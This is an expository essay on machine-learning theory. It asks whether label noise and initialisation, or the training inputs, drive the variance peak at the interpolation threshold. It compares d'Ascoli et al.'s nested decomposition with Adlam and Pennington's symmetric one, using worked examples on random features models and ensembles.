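# Whether label noise and initialisation, rather than training data, dominate the variance of overparameterised models

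## Variance, the interpolation threshold and three sources of randomness

A model trained twice, each time on fresh data and from new random starting weights, makes different predictions, and the differences are largest when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training set exactly. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, argued that in a simple two-layer neural network this variation comes from label noise and the random starting weights, not from which inputs were in the training set. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, and Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, disputed this attribution. They argued that it depends on the order in which one averages out the sources of randomness, and that in their models the largest share of the variation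 comes from sources acting jointly.

### Bias, variance and the peak in test error

Statisticians split the squared error of a predictor into two parts. Write ŷ(x) for the prediction at a test point x, and f(x) for the true value there. The prediction is random, because it depends on the training data and the starting weights. If E stands for the average over all that randomness, then

E[(ŷ(x) − f(x))²] = (E[ŷ(x)] − f(x))² + E[(ŷ(x) − E[ŷ(x)])²].

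The first term on the right is the bias (strictly, its square), which is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, the scatter of individual predictions around their average. One then averages both terms over test points. Suppose the true value is 10 and four training runs predict 8, 9, 12 and 15. The average prediction is 11, so the bias term is 1, the variance is 7.5, and the mean squared error is their sum, 8.5. Noise in the test labels would add a constant that no predictor can remove, and d'Ascoli and colleagues set it to zero.

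The textbook view is that larger models have less bias and more variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. Let n be the number of training examples and p the number of trained parameters. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which the model can first fit the training set exactly, which is p = n for the models discussed here. A model with p < n is underparameterised, and one with p > n is overparameterised. On the textbook view, test error is already high at the threshold and rises further beyond it.

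Measurements are consistent at the interpolation threshold but differ beyond it. Test error peaks near p = n and then falls again, often below the minimum of the earlier U-shaped curve. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this curve "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the observation to work by Manfred Opper about three decades before it was named.

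The peak does not appear in all trained networks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), early stopping and similar forms of regularisation can remove it, and scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally do not show it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory of the peak for realistic networks as still elusive, but notes that mathematicians can rigorously characterise the whole curve for linear regression, random features and kernel methods. That is why the debate over the source of the variance has mostly concerned simple models.

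### Linear regression at the threshold

The simplest model with a peak is linear regression, which has no hidden layer. Each training input x is a list of p independent numbers with mean zero and variance one (isotropic inputs). Its label is y = x·β + ε, where β is an unknown vector of coefficients with squared length r², and ε is label noise with variance σ². Least squares finds the coefficients that best fit the labels.

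Above the threshold, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training set perfectly, so we need a rule for choosing among them. Ridge regression chooses one by adding a penalty, of strength λ, on the squared size of the coefficients. As λ tends to zero, the solution approaches the smallest coefficient vector that fits perfectly, called the "ridgeless" solution. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same solution.

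Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the error of this solution when n and p are both very large and their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. Label noise contributes

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Above the threshold there is also a contribution r²(1 − 1/γ) that does not depend on the noise. It arises because, with fewer examples than coefficients, the training inputs do not span the input space, and the ridgeless solution sets the component of the coefficient vector to zero in the directions they miss.

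| p/n | Error from label noise | Error from unexplored directions | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ² | 0 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 9σ² | 0 | 0.0026 |
| 1.1 | 10σ² | 0.09r² | 0.0024 |
| 2 | σ² | 0.5r² | 0.17 |

Label noise therefore adds the same amount of variance to a model with twice as many parameters as examples as it does to one with half as many. Ten per cent either side of the threshold, the same noise adds nine or ten times as much, and at γ = 1 the formula diverges.

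The last column of the table shows why. Let X be the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs. Each singular value of X measures how far the inputs spread out along one direction, and the squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. Least squares estimates the slope of the function along a direction by dividing the variation in the labels by the spread of the inputs. If the spread is s, label noise of variance σ² produces noise of variance σ²/s² in the slope. When the inputs barely differ along a direction, noise alone can therefore produce a very large slope, and the prediction for a test point that extends in that direction will be far off. For isotropic inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the eigenvalues of large random matrices, puts the smallest non-zero eigenvalue at (1 − √γ)², which reaches zero exactly at the threshold.

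The variance peaks at p = n because each column of X, which lists the n training values of one input coordinate, is then almost entirely reproducible from the other columns. Least squares can estimate a coordinate's coefficient only from the part of its column that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce, and the variance of the estimate is the label noise variance σ² divided by the squared length of that part. For Gaussian inputs, this squared length is about n − p + 1, so the variances of the p coefficients add up to roughly σ²p/(n − p), or σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ = p/n. Beyond the threshold, the same argument applies to the rows. The part of each training example's row that the other rows cannot reproduce has a squared length of about p − n + 1, and the total variance is roughly σ²n/(p − n), or σ²/(γ − 1). At p = n, both squared lengths are only about 1. Adding parameters beyond that point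 lengthens the distinct part of each row, so the model can fit the noise in one label without large coefficients.

McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, likewise derives the location of the peak from the smallest singular value of the regression matrix. Small singular values alone do not produce a peak, though. Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, count them as one of three factors that must all be present. There must also be something for them to amplify. When σ = 0, every entry in the table's noise column is zero, and this regression has no peak.

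The amplified quantity need not be random noise. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* writes each label as the prediction of the best possible linear model plus an "uncapturable" residual, which can be random or a deterministic pattern that the model cannot represent. Hastie and colleagues give the exact version for isotropic inputs. If the model sees only some of the relevant input coordinates, carrying a fraction κ of the signal, the amplified quantity is σ² + r²(1 − κ) instead of σ². With r² = 1, noiseless labels and a model that sees 80 per cent of the signal, the amplified term at γ = 1.1 is 0.2/0.1 = 2, twice the size of the signal. A peak in test error is therefore not, on its own, evidence of noisy labels.

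### The random features model

Plain regression cannot settle the dispute, because it has no random starting weights. Its parameter count also equals the dimension of its inputs, so adding a parameter changes the data. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, list further differences from neural networks: its error is lowest below the interpolation threshold unless part of the signal is deliberately hidden from the model, and some positive ridge penalty always gives a lower error than no penalty.

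They turned instead to the random features model, as did d'Ascoli and colleagues. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had introduced random features in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, a family of nonlinear techniques whose cost grows quickly with the size of the training set. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, point out, one can equally regard the model as a two-layer neural network whose first layer never changes. For an input x of dimension d it computes

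ŷ(x) = a₁φ(θ₁·x/√d) + … + aₚφ(θₚ·x/√d).

The vectors θ₁ to θₚ are the first-layer weights, drawn at random once and then held fixed. The function φ is a fixed nonlinearity; d'Ascoli and colleagues use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts only the output weights a₁ to aₚ, by ridge regression on the n labels.

The model is linear in its output weights, so training is still linear regression. The n × p matrix of hidden activations replaces X, the threshold remains at p = n, and small singular values of the activation matrix amplify whatever the model cannot fit. But d is now separate from p, so one can add hidden units and cross the threshold without changing the training set.

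D'Ascoli and colleagues also divide what the model cannot fit into two kinds. "Stochastic noise" is the random corruption of the labels, while "deterministic noise" arises from the nonlinearity φ even when every label is correct.

The first-layer weights stand in for the random initialisation of a real network. The analogy is exact in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights from their initial values. A network with parameters w and initial values w₀ then behaves almost like its linear approximation around w₀. If its output starts near zero, that approximation is a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at w₀. These features are random because w₀ is random, and they stay fixed during training. Outside the lazy regime, a network changes its features as it learns, and both Hastie and colleagues and d'Ascoli and colleagues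 caution that the analogy then fails.

Three independent random draws now determine every prediction:

- S, the sampled training inputs;
- L, the noise in the training labels;
- I, the initialisation, meaning the random first-layer weights.

S, L and I are the only sources of randomness, because ridge regression has exactly one solution for any positive penalty. Two runs with the same S, L and I therefore give the same predictor. A network trained on small random batches would also vary with the choice of batches, but d'Ascoli and colleagues do not include this source in their calculations.

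### Two meanings of "training data"

The disputed claim is that L and I, and not S, produce the peak. Shortening this to "label noise and initialisation matter and the training data does not", as people often do, is misleading because a training set consists of both inputs and labels. Collecting a new one redraws the inputs (S) and the label noise (L) together, and in practice there is no other way to get fresh noise. If label noise accounts for much of the variance, then so does the training data, in the everyday sense of the term.

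Plain regression has no initialisation, so all of its variance comes from the training set. The only part of its error that diverges at the interpolation threshold is proportional to the label-noise variance σ². It is therefore correct to say both that label noise causes the peak and that the training set does.

The literature uses "training data" inconsistently. Adlam and Pennington observe that when theorists attribute variance to the training data, some redraw both inputs and labels, while others hold the inputs fixed and redraw only the label noise. Lin and Dobriban split the variance of the training set into parts for the samples and the noise, but they also use "training data" to mean the inputs alone.

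The choice of what to average over also affects the bias, because error from any source held fixed counts as bias. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed, so they call the whole contribution of the unexplored directions, r²(1 − 1/γ), bias. If the inputs are redrawn too, the unexplored directions differ from one training set to the next, and part of this error becomes variance. On average the ridgeless solution recovers a fraction 1/γ of β, which leaves a bias of r²(1 − 1/γ)² and a variance of r²(1 − 1/γ)/γ. At γ = 2, the 0.5r² in the table divides equally between the two. The variance stays finite and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 from above, so redrawing the inputs of a noiseless, fully specified regression produces some variance but no peak.

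With random features, the same choice determines whether the peak appears in the bias or the variance. Mei and Montanari average over label noise only. They find a peak even with noiseless labels, and under their definition this peak must be in the bias. d'Ascoli and colleagues, Adlam and Pennington, and Lin and Dobriban all average over S, L and I together before they compute the bias, which puts the same peak in the variance. These three groups are therefore decomposing the same variance.

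### Splitting a variance between two sources

The usual tool for the division is the law of total variance. Let a quantity Y depend on two independent random sources, A and B. Then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

The first term is the variance that A explains alone. It measures how much the average of Y over B changes as A changes. The second term is the variance of Y when A is fixed and B varies, averaged over A. The equation is always correct, but it can be badly misleading to read the two terms as "the variance due to A" and "the variance due to B".

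If A and B are independent tosses of a fair coin, each recorded as +1 or −1, their product Y = A × B is also +1 or −1 with equal probability and has variance 1. When A is fixed, the average of Y over B is zero for either value of A, so A alone explains none of the variance, and all of it appears to be due to B. When B is fixed instead, all of it appears to be due to A, by the same argument. Both calculations are correct. Knowing one coin gives no information about Y, while knowing both determines it, so all of the variance is interaction, which is variance that the two sources explain together and neither explains alone. The variance of the product of any two independent variables with mean zero is likewise all interaction.

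Most cases are less extreme. If A and B are independent and each have mean 1 and variance 1, their product has variance 3. Each source contributes 1 on its own, and their interaction contributes the remaining 1. Fixing A and averaging over B first assigns 1 to A and 2 to B. Reversing the order reverses the shares, because the interaction is always counted with the source averaged out first.

The noise term of plain regression has the same structure as the coin example. Label noise contributes x·X⁺ε to the prediction, where ε is the vector of noise values and X⁺, the pseudoinverse of X, is the matrix that turns labels into ridgeless coefficients. This term is a product of two factors, one that depends only on the training inputs and one that depends only on the noise. Its average over the noise is zero, and so is its average over Gaussian inputs, because X and −X are equally likely and exchanging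 them flips the sign. Hastie and colleagues hold the inputs fixed, so they count σ²/(γ − 1) as variance from label noise. If the noise is held fixed and the inputs are redrawn instead, the same quantity counts as variance from the inputs.

Training inputs (S), label noise (L) and initialisation (I) can be averaged over in six orders. D'Ascoli and colleagues average over label noise first, then initialisation, then training inputs. Adlam and Pennington, and Lin and Dobriban, instead use a symmetric decomposition, which lists each interaction separately.

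## The case for label noise and initialisation

The argument that label noise and initialisation produce the peak grew out of work on initialisation alone. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) asked why networks keep improving as they grow, even after they have enough parameters to fit the training set. They attributed this to a random error that every trained network carries from its starting weights and that shrinks as the network gets wider.

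### Why wider networks vary less

The argument relies on the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. For inputs x and x′ it is

Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ (∂ŷ(x)/∂wₖ)(∂ŷ(x′)/∂wₖ),

where the sum runs over all the parameters wₖ. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel is the same for every random initialisation and stays constant during training. In a network with h neurons per layer, it is a sum of random contributions from the neurons, and by the central limit theorem it fluctuates from one initialisation to the next by an amount of order 1/√h. Training also changes the kernel, but only by about 1/h, which is much smaller when h is large. Since the kernel determines what the network learns, predictions after training should also differ between initialisations by about 1/√h. In a fully connected network of fixed depth, the number of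 parameters p grows as h², so the fluctuations shrink as p^(−1/4).

For squared error, the expected error of a single network exceeds the error of the average network by exactly the variance, so the excess shrinks as 1/h. For classification, Geiger and colleagues reach the same result with a heuristic argument. A fluctuation in the output shifts the boundary between the two classes. If the boundary is already close to the best one, a small shift in either direction raises the error in proportion to the square of the shift. Doubling the width should therefore halve the excess error, which is the part of the error that comes from the starting weights.

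This scaling fails close to the interpolation threshold, where Geiger and colleagues offer a different argument. They use the hinge loss, which penalises an example until the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. A network just past the threshold can separate the training examples only narrowly, so it must scale up its whole output to reach that size. They estimate that the output grows as 1/(p − p*), where p is the number of parameters and p* is its value at the threshold. Differences between networks grow along with the output, and the test error peaks.

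### Averaging twenty trained networks

If the starting weights cause the excess error, averaging networks with different starting weights should remove it. Geiger and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images compressed to ten principal components (the ten directions along which the images vary most). At each width, they trained 20 networks on the same images from different starting weights, then averaged their outputs.

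The error of single networks peaked at the threshold and declined slowly beyond it, while that of the averaged networks was nearly flat beyond the threshold. The curve that Geiger and colleagues fitted to the single networks gives an error of about 6.6 per cent at 100,000 parameters and 5.9 per cent at a million, with a limit of 5.4 per cent for infinitely large networks. In a second test, with 30 principal components and networks of about 16,000 parameters, they varied the number of networks in the average. The error approached a limit of 2.1 per cent, and the excess over that limit fell in inverse proportion to the number of networks.

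The measured exponents only roughly match the predicted ones. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponents to the data, the excess error fell as p^(−0.42) instead of the predicted p^(−0.5), and it grew as the shift in the boundary to the power 2.5 instead of 2.

They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. For these networks, the threshold was just below 28 channels per layer.

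| Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, 40 to 64 channels | about 67–72% |
| Average of 20 networks, 40 to 64 channels | about 80.5–80.7% |
| One network, 1,280 channels | about 77.5% |

The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows roughly as the square of the number of channels. Twenty 64-channel networks therefore have about a twentieth as many weights as one 1,280-channel network, but their average was three percentage points more accurate. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed computing budget, it is best to train several networks somewhat above the threshold and average them.

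The same result shows that width affects more than the variance from initialisation. On MNIST too, the averaged networks did slightly better just above the threshold than at very large widths, so widening must also have made the average prediction a little worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that narrower networks adapt their features more during training.

These experiments are strong evidence that initialisation contributes to the peak. But they cannot show how it ranks against the other sources, because Geiger and colleagues used one training set throughout and added no label noise. Ranking the sources requires a model in which one can redraw each of them separately.

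### Three nested variances

d'Ascoli and colleagues chose the random features model for this purpose. Each training input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The label is a linear function of the input, with variance r² across inputs, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The signal-to-noise ratio is r/σ, so a ratio of 1 means that signal and noise have equal variance.

They then apply the law of total variance twice, which splits the variance of the prediction ŷ into three terms:

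- noise variance = E over S and I of Var_L(ŷ);
- initialisation variance = E over S of Var_I(E_L[ŷ]);
- sampling variance = Var_S(E_{L,I}[ŷ]).

A subscript names the source that the variance or average runs over, and one then averages each term over test points. In a simulation, one would measure the noise variance by fixing the training inputs and the first layer, retraining many times with new label noise, and recording how much the predictions vary. For the initialisation variance, one would average each model's predictions over the label noise, then compare these averages between first layers on the same training inputs. For the sampling variance, one would average over both noise and first layers, then compare the results between sets of training inputs. The three terms always add up to the total variance, but Adlam and Pennington object that the order of averaging is arbitrary, as do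 Lin and Dobriban.

Ridge regression's predictions are linear in the labels, so averaging them over label noise with mean zero gives the same prediction as training on clean labels. The initialisation variance is therefore the variance between random first layers when every label is correct. Linearity also makes the noise variance proportional to σ² and independent of the target function, while the other two variances and the bias are proportional to r² and independent of the noise. Changing the signal-to-noise ratio therefore changes the relative scale of the curves but not their shapes.

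### Calculating the terms

Each variance is a difference between two average products. Take two models and multiply their predictions at the same test point. Let M_SLI be the average product when the models share all three sources, which makes them identical. Let M_SI be the average when they share the training inputs and the first layer but have separate label noise, M_S the average when they share only the training inputs, and M₀ the average when they share nothing. Then

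noise variance = M_SLI − M_SI,

initialisation variance = M_SI − M_S,

sampling variance = M_S − M₀.

The bias needs one more quantity, the average product of a prediction and the true value.

d'Ascoli and colleagues calculate these averages in the limit where n, p and d all go to infinity with their ratios fixed. Ridge regression has an explicit solution, so each average product involves the inverse of a large random matrix that they build from the hidden activations. The nonlinearity makes this matrix awkward to handle. They therefore replace each activation with a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise, choosing the two parts so that the replacement has the same relevant statistics.

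The next step is the replica method from statistical physics. One can write the inverse of a matrix as a ratio of two Gaussian integrals, but averaging a ratio over random matrices is difficult. The replica method avoids the ratio by introducing several copies, or replicas, of the integral, averaging their product, which is easier, and then letting the number of copies tend to zero. The averaged integral depends on only a few numbers, which describe how similar the replicas are to one another. In the limit of large n, p and d, one set of values for these numbers dominates the integral, and d'Ascoli and colleagues solve for it.

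The method is not a proof, because it treats a whole number of copies as a quantity that can shrink to zero and assumes that the copies are interchangeable in the dominant solution. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore compared their formulas with simulations at d = 200 and found close agreement. In *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (2022), Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues rigorously justified the ridge regression results by a different method. The dispute over attribution is therefore not about whether d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated their terms correctly.

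### Two terms diverge and two level off

The main results are for n = d, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a ridge penalty of λ = 10⁻⁵, small enough to approximate the ridgeless solution. d'Ascoli and colleagues vary p and track how each term changes as p crosses the threshold.

| Term | At p = n, as λ → 0 | As p grows beyond n |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | diverges | falls towards a positive limit |
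| Initialisation variance | diverges | falls towards zero |
| Sampling variance | finite, with a kink | constant |
| Bias | finite, with a kink | constant |

The noise and initialisation variances therefore produce the peak of double descent in this model, and also all of the decline after it, since nothing else changes there. d'Ascoli and colleagues call these two contributions "the crux of the double descent". In Mei and Montanari's decomposition, the bias diverges instead, because they average over label noise alone.

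A later theorem explains the two plateaus. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that when random features models have more features than training examples and are trained without a ridge penalty, their average prediction over all possible first layers equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The result holds for a wide range of feature distributions, provided the matrix of training activations has full rank. ReLU features can violate this condition, but arbitrarily close smooth approximations to them satisfy it. With a small ridge penalty, the equality is approximate.

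The average over first layers is thus the same predictor whether p is slightly larger than n or a thousand times larger. d'Ascoli and colleagues compute the sampling variance and the bias after averaging over the first layer, so neither can depend on p above the threshold. This holds for any target function and any distribution of training inputs that meets the theorem's conditions. The plateau in the sampling variance is therefore correct, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the choice of training inputs is unimportant at the peak. It shows that this choice has a limited effect on the average over all first layers, but a real network has only one first layer.

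### Noise in the labels and noise from the activation function

To explain why initialisation matters even when every label is correct, d'Ascoli and colleagues treat part of the model's own output as noise. This noise comes from the activation function and is useless for fitting a linear target. It is deterministic because it is a fixed function of the input and the first layer. At p = n there is only one way to fit all the labels, so the fit must absorb this deterministic noise as well as any stochastic noise in the labels.

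The replacement of the activations by a linear part plus noise makes this precise. Let √ζ be the average slope of the activation function φ(z) over standard Gaussian z, and let η be the average of φ(z)². Each hidden activation then behaves like

√ζ · (θ·x/√d) + √(η − ζ) · w,

where θ is the unit's first-layer weight vector and w is a standard Gaussian number that acts as independent noise for every unit and every input. The ReLU has an average slope of 1/2 and an average square of 1/2, so ζ/η = 0.5. For a linear activation function the ratio is 1 and the noise term disappears.

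The model combines the activations using trained output weights a₁ to aₚ. The linear parts add up to a linear function of the input, which can match the target. The noise parts add up to √(η − ζ) · Σ aᵢwᵢ, which the model can use to fit the training labels exactly. At a new input, w takes new values, so this sum becomes an error with variance (η − ζ) · Σ aᵢ². The error is small while the output weights are small. Near p = n, however, the activation matrix has singular values close to zero, so an exact fit requires very large output weights, which make the error very large too. A different first layer gives different values of w and therefore a different error, which is why the initialisation variance diverges.

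The peak should therefore survive when the labels contain no noise, but vanish if the activation function is also linear. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) confirmed this in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, using the same three-way decomposition. When the label noise had five times the variance of the signal, the noise variance dominated the peak at p = n. With clean labels, the peak remained and the initialisation variance dominated it. Making the activation function more nonlinear strengthened the peak.

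D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli also found a second, smaller peak where the number of training examples equals the input dimension, n = d. There the linear part of the model has just enough examples to determine its d coefficients, and it overfits the label noise as plain linear regression does. This peak consists only of noise variance and disappears when the labels are clean. The two peaks are a useful check on the decomposition because they respond to different sources. However, they attribute the peak at p = n to "an interplay between initialization and noise variance".

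### Averaging K models

The calculation also predicts how much one gains by averaging models. Suppose K models share a training set but have independent first layers. At a given test point, let v be the variance of one model's prediction and c the covariance between the predictions of two models, which is positive because they learned from the same data. The variance of the average is

v/K + (1 − 1/K)c = c + (v − c)/K.

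Averaging K models leaves the bias unchanged, because the average has the same expected prediction as one model. Only v − c, the part of the variance that depends on the first layer, shrinks, and it does so exactly as 1/K.

d'Ascoli and colleagues work out what this means for each of their terms:

- noise variance with K models = V_shared + (V_noise − V_shared)/K;
- initialisation variance with K models = V_init/K;
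- sampling variance and bias stay the same.

Here V_noise and V_init are the values for a single model, and V_shared is the covariance that label noise creates between two models with the same training set and different first layers. Both models are trained on the same noisy labels and make some of the same errors, so averaging even infinitely many models does not remove V_shared.

In a made-up example near the threshold, let V_noise = 12, V_shared = 1 and V_init = 8, and let the sampling variance and bias sum to 1.

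| K | Noise variance | Initialisation variance | Sampling variance and bias | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 4 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.55 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.95 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging over first layers removes 19 of the 21 units of error, although the decomposition attributes only 8 to initialisation. The other 11 are variance from label noise that also depends on the first layer. Averaging cancels them because different first layers amplify the same label errors in different directions.

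In the ridgeless limit, v diverges at p = n while c stays finite. Because v/K also diverges for any finite K, no finite ensemble removes the peak completely. The peak vanishes in the limit of infinitely many models, where d'Ascoli and colleagues find that the test error decreases up to the threshold and is constant beyond it. This matches the nearly flat curve that Geiger and colleagues had measured with 20 networks on MNIST.

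Loureiro and colleagues reach the same result without label noise. They used twice as many training examples as input dimensions and a ridge penalty of 10⁻⁶. The error of a single model diverged at p = n, while the error of an infinite ensemble was smooth throughout. They conclude that the peak comes from overfitting "the particular realisation of the random weights". That is a reasonable description in their setting, since averaging over those weights removes the peak. But the model overfits the weights only in combination with a particular set of training inputs, and their calculation uses the same set for every model in the ensemble.

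d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli found that averaging ten random features models shrank the peak at p = n but hardly changed the one at n = d. They saw the same pattern in small trained networks with ten initialisations. In the formula, the peak at n = d belongs to V_shared, because models with different first layers solve the same linear regression problem and overfit its noise in the same way.

The theory gives less support to the practical advice of Geiger and colleagues. Dern and colleagues show that, above the threshold, an ensemble of random features models makes nearly the same predictions as one larger model with the same total number of parameters. Averaging and widening remove the same variance, so there is little reason to prefer one to the other. However, averaging the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 gave a gain of three percentage points over a much larger network. Geiger and colleagues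 suspect that this gain depends on features that change during training. If so, random features models cannot reproduce it.

### Splitting the data among the models

One can also give every model its own share of the training data. In an appendix, d'Ascoli and colleagues consider K models, each with its own first layer and its own n/K training examples. The models now have no source of randomness in common, so their covariance is zero and every part of the variance shrinks:

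test error = bias(n/K) + [noise + initialisation + sampling variance](n/K) / K,

where (n/K) means that one evaluates the term for a model with n/K training examples. Splitting therefore reduces the sampling variance and the shared effect of label noise, which averaging over first layers leaves alone. The cost is that each model learns from fewer examples, which usually increases its bias.

Splitting the data also moves the peak, because a model with n/K examples reaches its threshold at p = n/K instead of p = n. With 1,000 examples and five models, each model has 200 examples, so it is at its threshold with 200 features and well past it with 1,000. The appendix describes this as a shift towards the underparameterised side, which appears to be a mistake, since each model now has K times as many parameters per example.

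Averaging over first layers and splitting the data can each remove the peak near the original threshold, so the success of either method does not show that the factor it varies is the peak's only cause.

### From random features to trained networks

d'Ascoli and colleagues finished with a test on a real network and real images. They reduced the CIFAR-10 photographs to their first ten principal components and trained a five-layer network to predict whether the class number was odd or even. They compared single networks with the average of K = 20 networks that differed only in initialisation.

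The theory assumes lazy training, so they needed a way to control how far the weights moved. They took it from *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), in which the trained function is

F(x) = α[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)],

where f is the network's ordinary output, w₀ its initial weights and α the output scale. Subtracting the initial output makes F start at zero. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes F enough to fit the labels, so training ends before the weights have moved far. d'Ascoli and colleagues used scales of 10 and 100, with training lazier at 100.

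They report qualitative agreement with the random features model. The error of single networks peaked near the threshold and then declined, and averaging suppressed the peak. This is good evidence that the effect of averaging does not depend on Gaussian inputs, a linear target or a fixed first layer. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) also provides some support outside the lazy regime. With ensembles of 20 networks, the fluctuations between initialisations shrank as one over the square root of the width, and averaging improved performance, whether or not the networks learned new features.

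However, all the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment had the same training images and labels, so the experiment measured only how predictions change with initialisation. It does not test the three-way attribution, because it gives no estimate of sampling variance or noise variance and could not have revealed a large contribution from the training inputs.

More recent results show how slowly averaging can work when the labels are noisy. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Between two widths just below the peak, the error of a single network rose. The error of small ensembles rose too, and it fell consistently only when they averaged at least 32 networks. With entirely random labels, the test loss still rose towards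 the peak when they averaged 16 networks, the most they tried. We would expect this from the 1/K formula, because noisier labels increase the variance of each network, so averaging it away takes more networks. But the formula is exact only for squared error, and Cheng and Spiegel measured classification error in the first experiment and cross-entropy in the second. Their ensembles of 16 are also too small to show whether the remaining peak would vanish with more networks or whether part of it is an error that all the networks share.

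## The case for the interaction between training inputs and initialisation

In the random features model, averaging over first layers removes the peak in test error, and so does averaging over training sets with the first layer fixed. Adlam and Pennington therefore argue that the peak comes from variance that the training inputs and the initialisation produce only in combination.

The law of total variance can split a model's variance in different ways, depending on which source of randomness is averaged over first. An experimental study by Brady Neal and colleagues averaged over initialisation first and split the variance of neural networks into a part "due to sampling" and a part "due to optimization". In the random features model, this split attributes the whole divergence at the interpolation threshold to optimization. Averaging over the training set first attributes the same divergence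 to sampling.

### Measuring an interaction

Take two sources to begin with: the training set D, meaning inputs and label noise together, and the initialisation I. The symmetric decomposition has three terms, each averaged over test points:

V_D = Var(E[ŷ | D]),

V_I = Var(E[ŷ | I]),

V_DI = Var(ŷ) − V_D − V_I.

V_D and V_I are main effects, the variance that each source explains alone, and V_DI is the interaction.

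Adlam and Pennington show that V_DI cannot be negative by writing it as the average of a square. Draw two training sets, D and D′, and two first layers, I and I′, and train all four combinations. Then

V_DI = ¼ E[((ŷ(D, I) − ŷ(D′, I)) − (ŷ(D, I′) − ŷ(D′, I′)))²].

The interaction measures how much the effect of a new training set depends on the first layer or, equivalently, how much the effect of a new first layer depends on the training set. Suppose that swapping D for D′ moves a prediction from 3 to 5 with one first layer. If the same swap moves it from 4 to 6 with the other first layer, the two changes are equal and these four runs add nothing to the interaction. If the swap moves it from 4 to 1 instead, the changes differ by 5 and the runs add a lot.

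With three sources there are seven terms. Write U for the variance that a group of sources explains, so that U_S = Var(E[ŷ | S]), U_SI = Var(E[ŷ | S, I]) and U_SLI is the total variance. Then

V_S = U_S, V_L = U_L, V_I = U_I,

V_SL = U_SL − U_S − U_L,

V_SI = U_SI − U_S − U_I,

V_LI = U_LI − U_L − U_I,

V_SLI = U_SLI − U_SL − U_SI − U_LI + U_S + U_L + U_I.

Each formula subtracts whatever the smaller groups already explain. The last one adds the main effects back because the three pairs contain each of them twice. (Both the preprint and the published version of the paper misprint the formulas for V_LI and V_SLI, putting S and L in one place where I and L belong.)

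To check the formulas, let S, L and I be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let ŷ = S + 2SI + 3SLI. The total variance is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Averaging over L removes the last term, so U_SI = 5. S alone explains a variance of 1, and so do S and L together. L and I explain none, either separately or together. The formulas give V_S = 1, V_SI = 5 − 1 − 0 = 4 and V_SLI = 14 − 1 − 5 − 0 + 1 = 9, which match the squared coefficients.

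### Why there is only one such decomposition

Adlam and Pennington prove that this is the only decomposition into non-negative terms that treats all the sources alike and satisfies what they call the subset-sum relation. Under this relation, the variance that any group of sources explains equals the sum of the terms for that group and for every smaller group within it. For example, U_SI = V_S + V_I + V_SI. With three sources, this gives seven equations in seven unknowns, and one can solve them in order, starting with the single sources.

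Their proposition refers only to "random variables", but the proof that the terms are non-negative uses independent copies of each source, so the sources must be independent. If A and B were the same coin flip and ŷ = A, each would explain a variance of 1, both together would still explain 1, and the interaction would be −1. This problem does not arise in the random features model, where S, L and I are independent by construction, but it could with real data if, say, some kinds of image are mislabelled more often than others.

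The uniqueness also depends on accepting the subset-sum relation, which requires V_S to be exactly the variance that S explains by itself. Without that relation, one could divide every interaction equally among its sources, giving S the amount V_S + V_SL/2 + V_SI/2 + V_SLI/3. This split is symmetric, non-negative and complete, and it produces just one number per source, but it attributes to S variance that disappears when one averages over the first layer.

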